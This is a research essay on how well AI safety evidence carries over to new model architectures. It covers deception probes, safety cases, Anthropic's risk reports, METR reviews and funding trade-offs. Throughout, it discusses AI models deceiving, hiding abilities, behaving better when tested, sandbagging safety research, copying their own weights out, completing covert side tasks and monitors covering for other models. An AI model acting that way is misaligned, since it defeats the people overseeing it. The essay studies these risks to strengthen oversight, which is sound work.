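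But they were searching for differences, so these features are weak evidence of how often alignment-relevant concepts fail to carry over. The search is also noisy. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) points out that many features this kind of crosscoder assigns to one model are shared concepts.

The "Alice" and "Bob" experiment suggests a way around part of the problem. If a probe can read what a model represents as true, an auditor can compare that with the model's output. This comparison relies on factual concepts, where convergence is more plausible, and doesn't require a representation of intent. It would miss deception by omission and misleading answers made up only of true statements.

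Researchers could test directly whether different architectures represent intent in similar ways. They would train a transformer and a Mamba model to have the same hidden motive. On the transformer, they would fit one probe for "cat" and another for intent to deceive, then translate both probes to the Mamba model using only ordinary text. If the "cat" probe still worked but the deception probe didn't, the translation would be sound and the failure would be specific to intent.

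### What it costs to move a method

Where researchers had a comparable transformer, refitted probes and detectors were nearly as accurate on the other architecture. From BTLM to Mamba, the average change in AUROC ranged from a gain of a few hundredths to a loss of about 0.05, depending on the kind of probe or detector. There is no such estimate yet for looped models, but the lens results suggest that their accuracy could depend heavily on where and how an examiner reads the state.

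Publication dates give a rough idea of how long it takes to apply interpretability methods to a new architecture. The first paper on Mamba appeared in December 2023, and Paulo and colleagues published their tests in April 2024. The gap was about five months for Huginn and six for Dream. The work itself may have taken much less time, since these gaps include periods when nobody was working on the problem. The gaps also cover only the time to a first demonstration, not to a detector that a developer could rely on.

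Validation is probably the larger expense. Suppose a refitted deception probe misses about 10% of cases and the developer wants to know that rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The number of examples required is

1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 384

Each example has to show the new model deceiving, so most would probably have to come from versions the developer trained to deceive. In a looped model, the developer may have to repeat the check for several passes through the loop.

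### What would count as failure

A method has failed to transfer if researchers refit it properly and it still reveals no more than the transcript does. To attribute the failure to the architecture, they also need to know how much results vary between two models with the old architecture. Without the second Pythia for comparison, the correlation of 0.74 with Mamba would have looked like a much bigger loss than it was.

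A finding fails if an intervention based on it doesn't have the predicted effect. By that standard, knowledge of induction circuits transferred only partly to Mamba, because the circuit was there but some of the information was one position away from where researchers had expected it.

Developers can test a trained tool on a new model by measuring its error rates on labeled examples from that model, at the cutoff they use in practice. In a hypothetical example, a probe caught 80% of deceptive answers on the old model and raised false alarms on 2% of honest ones. An honest answer was therefore 4.9 times as likely as a deceptive one to raise no alarm (0.98 / 0.20). On the new model, the probe still raises false alarms on 2% of honest answers but catches only 40% of deceptive ones, so this likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6 (0.98 / 0.60).

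The developer could easily miss this because the probe still runs, its false-alarm rate hasn't changed, and it raises fewer alarms than before, which looks like an improvement.

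## How much of a safety case survives a change of design

A probe that no longer catches deception does the most harm when a larger argument depends on it. Developers increasingly set out such arguments as safety cases, which safety-critical industries have used for decades. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should also be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. When a system's design changes, its developer has to work out which parts of that explanation still hold.

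### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model will not sabotage safety research". Evidence is established facts, such as test results. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it usually depends on assumptions about the system and how people use it.

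A redesign can break the argument of a safety case even when the evidence looks the same. For example, written reasoning that shows no signs of misalignment no longer supports the claim that the model is safe if the new design can plan at length without writing.

Some safety cases omit the argument that links their evidence to their claims. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Feakins and colleagues object that the template gives evidence for one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but not the argument linking them. This omission matters more after a redesign, because a reader would look to the argument for assumptions to recheck.

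Buhl and colleagues' template is an inability argument, meant to show that a model couldn't cause a harm even if it tried. A control argument is meant to show that monitoring and other safeguards would stop the model, and a propensity argument is meant to show that the model wouldn't try. Evidence of alignment supports propensity arguments directly. It also supports inability arguments, because a misaligned model might hide its abilities during capability tests.

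Inability arguments are fairly easy to redo for a new architecture, since the developer can run the same capability tests again. But they stop holding as models become more capable, whether or not the design changes.

### "No worse than the last one"

A developer can also argue by comparison. If people accept the risk from an existing model, and a new model is no riskier, they should accept the new one too:

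risk of new model ≤ risk of old model + a small margin

Arguing that a new system is at least as safe as the old one is attractive when nobody can measure the absolute risk. The argument is weak if the old system's safety was never established, and Lee and colleagues note that developers often compare AI with human or automated systems that were never formally certified.

The comparison also requires the tests to relate to real use in the same way for both models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model misbehaves in 1% of test runs. If the old model misbehaves half as often in tests as in real use, its real rate is 2%. If the new model is better at recognizing tests and misbehaves only a tenth as often in tests as in real use, its real rate is 10%. Based on the test results, the developer would wrongly report that the two models were equally safe.

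A design change undermines a comparative argument when it alters the link between the score and the risk. A more compact number format probably does not affect that link, but extra internal reasoning could weaken it for several kinds of evidence.

Small changes can add up too. If each new model is at most 20% riskier than the one before, a reviewer might approve every step, yet after ten steps the risk could be 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times the original. Comparing each model with a fixed reference model avoids this, but each new model resembles the reference less.

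### How safety engineers treat a modified product

According to Lee and colleagues, the justification in a traditional engineering safety case mostly stays settled until the next design change or certification cycle. Engineers have usually divided the top claim into smaller ones about components, processes and operating conditions, so when a design changes they can look for the claims that depend on the modified part.

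Neural networks are harder to divide this way. A developer who loops some of a transformer's layers may change how much reasoning appears in the text, what the activations mean and what the network learns easily. The developer can't recheck one component and assume the rest of the safety case still holds.

Feakins and colleagues stress that a safety case should run from the start of development until the system goes out of service. They criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. In their view, AI developers use these cases to argue that a system is safe because they tested it and found nothing wrong. Aircraft manufacturers test engines, for example against bird strikes, but they also base their case on the engineering decisions they made to prevent physical harm.

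For a new AI architecture, starting the safety case early would mean considering the risks before building it. Feakins and colleagues give the example of managers weighing designs that perform better but obscure written reasoning, the trade-off that GPT-6 Astra raised. If the safety case starts just before release, it is too late to influence that choice, and the developer has already paid for the training run.

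They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. Greenblatt has criticized AI safety cases on similar grounds, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that, in established practice, the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

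It is less certain that these methods can handle advanced AI. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers start by drawing a boundary around the system and specifying the conditions in which it will operate. Long, a doctoral student in the same York research community as Feakins and colleagues, argues that applying these steps to a highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific problems. For instance, if a model helps design its successor, it is unclear whether the successor belongs inside the boundary.

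### What Anthropic's risk reports rely on

Anthropic has tried to state in advance which later models its arguments cover. In a pilot report about Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) left out most evidence gathered after that model's release to make the analysis easier to apply to other models, and listed the conditions a later model had to meet for the arguments to apply. Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not.

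Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, concludes that the risk of the model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe is "very low but not negligible". It bases this on the model's similarity to an earlier model, its training incentives, an alignment assessment and limits on how much it can reason without writing the reasoning down.

The similarity argument starts from Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic says that people had used that model so widely that they would probably have seen warning signs if it consistently pursued dangerous goals. Because Opus 4.6 was similar in training and capabilities, Anthropic considered it very unlikely to have such goals either. Anthropic calls this "not a fully general form of argument", because it works only for a model with a similar, closely observed predecessor that isn't much less capable.

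Anthropic also argues from incentives, as Grosse's sketch does. It says its RL tasks are generally too narrow to reward seeking power, but that it knows of no precise definition of "narrow" to check them against. It therefore gave Opus 4.5 its training code and had the model score each RL environment from 0 to 100 for this risk. No environment scored above 18, though the grader failed to run on a small minority of them.

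The alignment assessment found no evidence that Opus 4.6 had dangerous, consistent goals, so Anthropic also had to argue that the model couldn't have hidden them. That argument depends heavily on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic claims that if the text doesn't legibly discuss a topic, the model probably isn't doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. It has little confidence in the stronger claim that the text gives a complete account of a model's thinking.

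Two results support that claim. Paraphrasing the model's reasoning on math problems did not hurt its performance, so the model does not seem to store hidden information in the exact wording. In SHADE-Arena, a test where a model must complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main job, Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time with monitored reasoning and 16% without reasoning.

Anthropic lists circumstances that would call the case into doubt. Several correspond closely to parts of the argument:

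| Part of the case | What it relies on | A change that would call it into doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Prior models had no dangerous goals | Similarity to Opus 4.5 | Five times as many RL episodes, or gains equivalent to five times the compute, compared with the previous model |
| The alignment assessment found no such goals | Behavioral tests, monitoring and interpretability | A newly fine-tuned model in broad use, without a new audit |
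| The model couldn't have hidden them | Limited reliability and readable reasoning | A qualitatively different reasoning mechanism that moves dramatically more reasoning out of readable text |
| Safeguards would catch sabotage | Limited ability to act covertly | A SHADE-Arena score above 60% |
| People would notice problems in safety research | Human participation | Full automation of a critical safety function without expert review |

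The list allows partial reuse of an earlier assessment. A fine-tuning run that uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute may not need a new assessment if Anthropic has good reason to expect no important change. A model fine-tuned from the same base in a similar way might need only a lighter audit, consisting of automated tests, a review of the training data and SHADE-Arena.

The condition about reasoning is the most relevant to architecture, but it sets no numerical threshold. A developer whose model loops its layers twice could deny that the mechanism is qualitatively different, even though the model does more internal reasoning. The condition could also miss an ordinary transformer that gradually gets better at reasoning without writing out its steps. That model might still need a new assessment, because Anthropic also requires one after an improvement in reasoning equal to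 at least three months of early-2025 progress.

The fivefold limit allows drift because it compares each model with the one before. Three successive models could each use four times as much RL as their predecessor and stay within the limit, but the last would use 64 times as much as the original. The condition about reasoning ability compares new models with Opus 4.6 itself, so it should catch this drift if the tests still measure that ability accurately.

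Losing the alignment evidence would weaken some parts of the safety case more than others. One risk is that a model underperforms slightly but often on safety research. Anthropic rates the model's lack of inclination to do this as a strong protection and monitoring as a weak one. For the risk that a model copies its own weights to an outside server, it rates both protections as moderate and adds others. A redesign that made the alignment evidence unreliable would therefore leave little protection against slight, frequent underperformance.

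Later reports keep much of this structure. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), for Claude Mythos Preview, again uses experience with prior models and treats opaque reasoning and keeping secrets as relevant capabilities. The August 2026 report, which mainly covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased Model 2, lists as a limitation that capabilities and inclinations "might change suddenly with scale", which would make similarity to a smaller model a poor guide. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

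### METR's review of October 2026

METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since the pilot. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the August report's argument about misalignment. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

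If a model is safe mainly because it can't do enough damage, a more capable successor needs a different safety argument, even if the architecture stays the same. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk, so an unchanged risk rating for the next model would provide little reassurance.

The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. Examples withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

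### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI has moved part of the process to an earlier stage, as Feakins and colleagues recommend. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each level of AI capability brings new complexity.

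*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account by 卜, reports that documentation under OpenAI's training safety guidelines should cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring. Agents look for flawed RL environments that would let a model cheat, and staff track whether the model recognizes tests and changes its behavior in response. The training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

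A colleague who didn't help draft the safety case writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to start a plan for pausing all affected runs.

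The dissenting report is a natural place to challenge evidence inherited from an older design, for example by asking whether anyone has validated a deception probe on the new architecture. But by the time an RL run begins, the developer has already chosen the architecture and pretrained the model. Reviewing the design earlier would be cheaper, and the developer can calculate at least one relevant property, Redwood's measure of opaque depth, before any training.

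The people with vetoes also work for the company that wants the model, although the guidelines give internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the case. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, doubts that such a system would work even with outside auditors, arguing that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Decisions would therefore depend on unprincipled judgments made under heavy pressure to continue, and a dangerous model could go ahead with formal approval.

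### A worked example

Likelihood ratios can show roughly how much of a case survives, as in this example with invented numbers. Before looking at the evidence, a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, so the odds that it is aligned are 4 to 1. The developer then gets a good result from each of the four kinds of evidence. Later, the developer changes the design, repeats the assessment and gets four good results again.

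| Evidence | Ratio for the old design | Ratio for the new design | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 4 | 4 | The developer reruns the tests, and they work as well as before |
| Written reasoning | 5 | 1.5 | A misaligned model can now plan more without writing |
| Internals | 3 | 1 | Nobody has validated the tools on the new design |
| Training | 2 | 1.2 | The recipe is similar, but the new network may learn different goals from it |
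| Product | 120 | 7.2 | |

For the old design, the odds of alignment rise to 4 × 120 = 480 to 1, so the chance of misalignment is 1 / 481, or about 0.2%. For the new design, the odds rise to 4 × 7.2 = 28.8 to 1, so the chance of misalignment is 1 / 29.8, or about 3.4%. The new model passed every check that the old one did, but its chance of misalignment is about 16 times as high.

The developer could recover some of the loss by refitting and validating its internal tools. If that brought their ratio back to 3, the chance of misalignment would fall to about 1.1%. If the developer instead copied the old ratios into the new safety case, it would report 0.2%, a figure its evidence wouldn't support.

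Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent given whether the model is aligned. That assumption fails if misaligned models that can hide from one check can usually hide from the others too.

Suppose that aligned models always pass and that 10% of misaligned models are skilled concealers, which pass the checks on behavior, reasoning and internals every time. To keep the separate ratios at 4, 5 and 3, the other 90% must pass those checks 16.7%, 11.1% and 25.9% of the time. If their results are independent of one another, the share of all misaligned models that pass all three checks is

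0.1 + 0.9 × 0.167 × 0.111 × 0.259 ≈ 0.104

The combined ratio is then 1 / 0.104, or about 9.6, instead of 4 × 5 × 3 = 60. With the ratio of 2 for training, the chance of misalignment under the old design is about 1.3%, more than six times the original estimate. Almost all the misaligned models that pass are concealers, so another check that concealers can pass would hardly help.

With the same share of concealers, the chance under the new design is about 3.9%. The redesign now triples the risk instead of multiplying it by 16, mostly because the old case was much weaker than it looked. A developer who ignores the overlap can overstate both how strong the old case was and how much of it the redesign destroyed.

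Evidence from training can also overlap with the starting estimate. If the developer arrived at 20% by thinking about the training recipe, multiplying by 2 for the same recipe counts that evidence twice. Without that factor, the chance of misalignment under the old design would be 0.4%, assuming the other checks were independent.

Real safety cases have the same problem, but without the numbers. Anthropic's August report concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely", based on four claims, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one, but only to the extent that they wouldn't all fail together. In the Opus 4.6 case, the model's limited ability to reason without writing it down supports both the claim that it couldn't hide its goals and the claim that safeguards would catch it, so one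 architectural change could weaken both.

### When AI systems build the successor

AI systems already do much of the work of building new models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of Anthropic's production code. Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

A safety case based on good engineering decisions needs someone who can explain those decisions. People can still choose the architecture when an AI system writes the code. But if the AI system proposes a new way to connect layers and it works better in experiments, the engineers may know that it works without knowing why. They can review the code line by line and still not know how a network trained with it will behave, much as the wiring diagram didn't explain how Thompson's evolved circuit worked.

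AI systems also supply much of the evidence. Opus 4.5 scored the RL environments for Opus 4.6 and monitored at least 10% of most Anthropic users' prompts to the coding tool Claude Code. Claude models graded much of the training and testing, and the August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment.

Anthropic considered whether its models might cover for one another. Staff spent tens of hours reading transcripts, some chosen at random, and did not find many important misses or any sign of deliberate tampering with scores. They read only a handful of the SHADE-Arena transcripts. Anthropic also staged situations that might lead a monitoring model to overlook another copy's misbehavior. It saw nothing concerning, though it relied largely on Opus 4.5 to grade those tests.

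Suppose an honest AI judge misses 10% of misaligned models and never flags an aligned one. Its clean verdict then has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of alignment. If there is a 30% chance that the judge would cover for a misaligned model, the probability that a misaligned model gets a clean verdict rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the ratio falls to about 2.7. The 30% must be the chance that the judge is dishonest given that the model is misaligned. That chance could be high if the judge helped train the model, because whatever corrupted one may have corrupted the other.

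A model with a new design can still inherit traits from its predecessors. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on transcripts from earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. Some of the oldest models in that chain had incentives to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Anthropic describes this as the main indirect incentive it knows of for Opus 4.6 to make its reasoning look a certain way, and a developer who examined only the latest stage of training would miss it.

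Developers also need to assess each design before the next one replaces it. If a full assessment takes eight weeks and the design changes every twelve, a developer that doesn't wait for the assessment has a current safety case for only the last four weeks of each cycle. If AI help shortens the cycle to six weeks and the assessment still takes eight, the safety case is never current. The developer then has to slow down, limit what the model may do, or hand more of the assessment to AI systems.

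Outside reviews already arrive late. METR's October review appeared about 14 weeks after mid-July, the date the August report's assessment applied to, and by then Anthropic had assessed Mythos 5.1. The second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), took about 16 weeks. With extensive access to nonpublic data, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low.

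If a model crosses a threshold in July and that finding is disputed in November, the dispute comes too late to inform how the model is used in August. The delay matters most within Anthropic, which used Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it. A new model can therefore start helping to build its successor before anyone outside the company has reviewed the case for trusting the new model.

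## Research on transformers or on methods for any architecture

If developers can deploy a new architecture before anyone has finished assessing it, much of the assessment has to rest on earlier research on other architectures. Funders therefore have to decide how much to spend on studying today's transformers and how much on methods meant for any architecture. One team could spend two years learning to read a looped transformer's activations, while another works on theory, such as natural latents, that may never yield a usable test but would not depend on the model having loops.

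Supporters of research on language models argue that it will help even if the first AI capable of taking over is a different kind of system, such as one that gains most of its abilities by updating a memory bank, a hybrid that relies heavily on symbolic programs, or an AI that learns to pursue goals before it learns much about the world. They assume that the new system is at least as powerful as current models but not wildly superhuman, and that developers can train it to do specific things.

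### Rerunning the experiments

Part of the argument is that researchers could apply their work directly to a system with a new architecture. This is clearest for behavioral tests and the software that runs them, but it also applies to many experiments on how misalignment arises and how to find it. Researchers could give the new system a hidden motive and have teams look for it, as Samuel Marks and colleagues did with a language model. In other experiments, researchers train a model on tasks with flawed graders, where it learns to cheat, and then check whether it misbehaves elsewhere. The same tasks might work on the new system without changes. The old results would not carry over, but researchers could reuse the questions and much of the code, and AI coding assistants could do most of the work of repeating the experiments.

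Supporters also expect sparse autoencoders and similar tools to work on other designs, for reasons that don't depend on transformers. A system with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for any one task, so most of its parts should be inactive during that task. People can also follow a few active parts more easily than thousands. If different systems represent the world in similar ways, researchers could translate unfamiliar parts into the concepts of a language model they already understand. Some technical fixes might carry over too. For example, ordinary sparse autoencoders underestimate how active a feature is because they penalize total feature strength, and a variant called JumpReLU addresses this. Supporters have no comparable reason to expect steering to transfer, though it worked to some degree in the experiments on Mamba and Dream.

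*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), a study of a diffusion language model, presents its experiments as a template for future models with latent reasoning. According to the paper, many of the experiments, including the measurements of opaque serial depth and monitorability, should be straightforward to apply to new designs. If a future model did worse on them, they would detect the loss of transparency but not repair it, so researchers would still need tools that translate the model's latent reasoning into text, such as natural language autoencoders.

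Supporters of the argument acknowledge its limits. Studies of written reasoning would transfer poorly to a system that doesn't write any. More fundamentally, the new system might generalize differently. A test that reliably identifies sycophantic language models might not predict how the new system behaves. A hidden motive that researchers train into the new system might also resemble an accidental one less closely than it would in a language model. In either case, rerunning the study would take little work, but the results would be hard to interpret.

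### Language models as builders and inspectors of the successor

Research on language models could also help indirectly, because these models will probably help build whatever replaces them. Badly misaligned models might sabotage alignment work on the successor or steer it towards their own goals. Developers could still get some use out of misaligned models by restricting what they can do or offering them deals, but would be much better off with aligned ones.

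Besides not scheming, the models would have to try hard on research questions where nobody can easily check the answer, and not announce too early that the successor is aligned. Training today's models to be more honest about their own research could therefore make a later design safer, even though nobody studied that design. Trusted language models could also monitor the successor's actions, even if the two have nothing in common internally.

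In *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025), Grace Kind shares the hope that current models can help with alignment research, but warns that a system made of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned. In one espionage campaign that Anthropic reported, attackers split the work into innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm. A misaligned successor could direct aligned language models in the same way. Kind's partial answer is that whatever coordinates the tasks probably needs to know what they are for, so its alignment would matter, but this offers little reassurance if the misaligned successor is the coordinator.

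Better-aligned models may also be more useful for capabilities research, including inventing the new architecture. Supporters regard this as the usual objection to alignment research and don't think a change of architecture makes it much stronger.

### Byrnes's case for a very different successor

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way a brain does, expects much less to carry over. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything. He thinks someone will eventually discover a learning algorithm like the human cortex's, and that it will reach superintelligence with very little computation.

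In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes accepts that Claude's apparent niceness is some evidence about current language models, but denies that it is much evidence about brain-like AI. Pretraining turns observations directly into behavior, because a model that sees people write a certain word in a certain context learns to write that word there. Byrnes attributes about 99% of a language model's competent behavior to this imitation, and thinks it also gives the model human-like habits and motives. Human feedback then selects among behaviors the model already has.

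A brain-like AI would have no such stock of human behavior to select from, because everything it did would come from reinforcement learning. If it saw a man queuing for ice cream, it would learn that queuing is a way to get ice cream, but it wouldn't start wanting to queue or caring whether he got any. Its desires would depend on a reward function written in code, and Byrnes says nobody knows what to write there.

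The 99% is a rough guess, and Byrnes says it may stop being true as developers use more RL. If Lambert is right that RL now takes more compute than pretraining, language models may be getting more like the systems Byrnes worries about. Experiments on what RL does to language models' motives would then be more relevant to his scenario than earlier work on chatbots was.

Byrnes also doubts that weaker AI systems could supervise a brain-like one, because the brain-like system would keep learning as it worked. Suppose it has spent six months developing a strategy for a new company, and a weaker AI checks 0.1% of its decisions. The weaker AI hasn't learned what the stronger one learned in those six months, so it might have to redo most of the project to judge a single decision. If it did learn all of that, its own motives might change.

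Timing is a further problem for anyone who plans to rerun old experiments. Byrnes guesses that getting to superintelligence from a brain-like AI that still seems irrelevant will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, over at most two years. He expects developers to reach superintelligence before they deploy the new AI at all, so researchers would have no records of real use to learn from. He also thinks that by the time the AI could help with alignment research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it. He concludes that researchers have to prepare while the new paradigm still looks unimportant.

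Byrnes expects language models to remain research tools, in the same category as search engines and programming libraries, rather than discover the new paradigm themselves. Even if they did discover it, he sees the world before the change as a lesser problem that most of the field is already working on.

The comparison with search engines seems too modest for models that write most of a developer's production code, as Claude does at Anthropic. But writing code is different from inventing a learning algorithm, so this doesn't refute the first reply.

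Funders don't have to accept all of these predictions to support Byrnes's work. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he gives what he calls a diplomatic argument: nobody knows what form the most capable AI will take, so different researchers should prepare for different possibilities, and work on the brain-like one has far fewer resources. His research is not general in the way Wentworth's is, because it prepares for one particular alternative to the transformer. It might be of little use if some other design arrived first.

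### A simple model of the choice

Suppose, for illustration, that a grant for transformer-specific research yields 10 units of safety if transformers remain in use and 4 if a different architecture replaces them. The same grant spent on methods for any architecture yields 5 units in either case.

If p is the probability that the transformer persists, the expected yield of specific work is

10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

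This is greater than 5 if p is more than 1/6, so a funder who thinks transformers have only a 20% chance of lasting should still choose specific work, though its advantage is small (5.2 units to 5).

Now suppose that only 1 unit carries over to a different design. The expected yield becomes 1 + 9p, and specific work wins only if p is more than 4/9. In general, if c units carry over, specific work wins when

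p > (5 − c) / (10 − c)

At c = 0 the threshold is 1/2. At 5 or more, specific work never does worse, however likely a replacement is.

Two people who agree about the future of the transformer can therefore still disagree about what to fund, because they disagree about c. The value of c is probably high for behavioral tests and low for a study of written reasoning. Researchers can raise c by designing their experiments to run on other systems. If p is 50%, raising c from 1 to 4 adds 1.5 units to the expected yield, which may justify some extra documentation and more flexible code.

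There are also cases between the transformer persisting and being replaced. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the main discoveries behind today's models, from neural networks in the 1950s to chain of thought in 2024, and treats them as an evolutionary tree. The important question is then how much of a new paradigm the next system needs. A looped transformer would share a very recent ancestor with current models, so perhaps 7 of the 10 units would carry over. A brain-like AI would be a distant relative, so even 1 unit might not carry over.

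### What the model leaves out

In the model, a unit of safety is equally valuable whichever design wins, but it should be worth more on the more dangerous design. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* describes a similar toy model that takes this into account. With invented numbers, suppose that the first superintelligence is equally likely to be a language model or something else, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% in the first case and 80% in the second. The overall risk is then 50%.

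| What a research effort achieves | Overall risk afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Cuts the risk from language models by a tenth, to 18% | 49% |
| Raises the chance that a language model comes first by a tenth, to 55% | 47% |
| Cuts the risk from other designs by a tenth, to 72% | 46% |

The post uses this kind of reasoning to argue that someone who considers language models unusually safe could rationally work on making them more capable. It acknowledges that the equal changes of a tenth are arbitrary. Making an unknown design safer might be so hard that the effort would be wasted.

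In this example, cutting risk by a given proportion is worth four times as much on the other designs. Applying that weight to the investment model raises the threshold for specific work from 1/6 to 4/9 if 4 units carry over, and from 4/9 to 16/21, or about 76%, if only 1 does.

A shortage of time can favor either kind of research. Suppose general work needs ten years to produce its 5 units, and there is only a 50% chance of having that long. Its expected yield falls to 2.5 units, which is less than transformer-specific work yields even if the transformer is certain to disappear, assuming 4 units carry over. But carrying those units over also takes time, since someone has to redo the experiments on the new design. If Byrnes is right that there will be two years or less to do this, the number that carry over may be closer to 1.

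The model also compares whole grants without asking how many people already do each kind of work. Suppose that the value of a field grows with the logarithm of its size, so that one more researcher adds the field's yield divided by the number already in it. Let 400 people do specific work and 20 do general work, with p = 0.8 and c = 4:

- One more person on specific work adds 8.8 / 400 = 0.022.
- One more person on general work adds 5 / 20 = 0.25.

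One more researcher would add about 11 times as much in general work as in specific work, even though specific work has the higher yield. The best split of these 420 people would be about 268 to 152, assuming more than a hundred newcomers could do useful theory. That is doubtful because the field has few experienced supervisors and gets little feedback from experiments.

AI labor could change the yields. If AI assistants could repeat most published experiments on a new design within days, c might rise to 6, and specific work would yield more than general work at any value of p. But AI assistants might also speed up theory. If they doubled the yield of general work to 10, it would match specific work even if the transformer were certain to persist. AI labor also helps less with the hardest part of a rerun, which is establishing that the test still measures what it used to.

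### How researchers divide their time

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of safety funding or papers by whether the work depends on a particular architecture. Byrnes guesses that more than 95% of the people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Even so, many of them may be doing work that would apply to other designs.

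Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* is the closest thing to a count. It estimates how many people work full time on each research agenda and lists some of the year's papers and posts.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time researchers | Outputs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering networks | 100–200 | 33 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 | 44 |
| How structure develops during training, including singular learning theory | 10–50 | 14 |
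| Natural abstractions | 1–10 | 10 |
| Heuristic explanations, the approach of the Alignment Research Center | 1–10 | 5 |
| Brain-like AI | 1–5 | 6 |

Arb Research also estimates that more than 500 people work on "iterative alignment", the routine work of adjusting models' behavior, most of which happens inside AI companies. Its estimates for eight of its nine theory agendas total between 14 and 73 people, and it gives no estimate for the ninth, agent foundations.

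These figures are rough. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and probably counted some researchers under several agendas. The categories also don't separate work specific to one architecture from work that applies more generally. Someone who studies sparse autoencoders on transformers may be developing a method that also works on Mamba, and a theory may turn out not to apply to any architecture. The review is good evidence that few people work on theory or on brain-like AI, but it can't show what share of the field's work would still apply after a change of architecture.

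### Preserving useful properties while preparing fallbacks

Experts also disagree about how long current designs will last. Those interviewed for UK AISI's report on oversight disagreed about whether latent reasoning will become the dominant approach. If it did, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear. The interviews predate the reports about Astra and the recent evidence, cited in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), that written reasoning is becoming less informative.

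The experts were also divided on whether monitoring a system's actions, and blocking or undoing suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. This matters for funding because these safeguards depend very little on the architecture. If they are enough, developers can manage with weaker evidence of alignment; otherwise they need stronger evidence before deployment, and they could lose much of it if the architecture changes.

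One recommendation from Taylor and colleagues, who don't try to settle what the next architecture will be, is to preserve the properties that make oversight possible. They advise developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, store enough records to reproduce and investigate worrying behavior, and avoid training on the most informative and fragile signals. The signals kept out of training should also be unlikely to fail for the same reasons as those used in it.

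In the investment model, this means that developers can influence p. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.6 units to the yield of specific work if 4 units carry over, and 0.9 if only 1 does. Unlike the strategy in *When capabilities work is the safe bet*, keeping reasoning in text doesn't require making language models more capable. But developers who do it give up any extra performance the alternative would have provided, and a competitor may not be willing to do the same.

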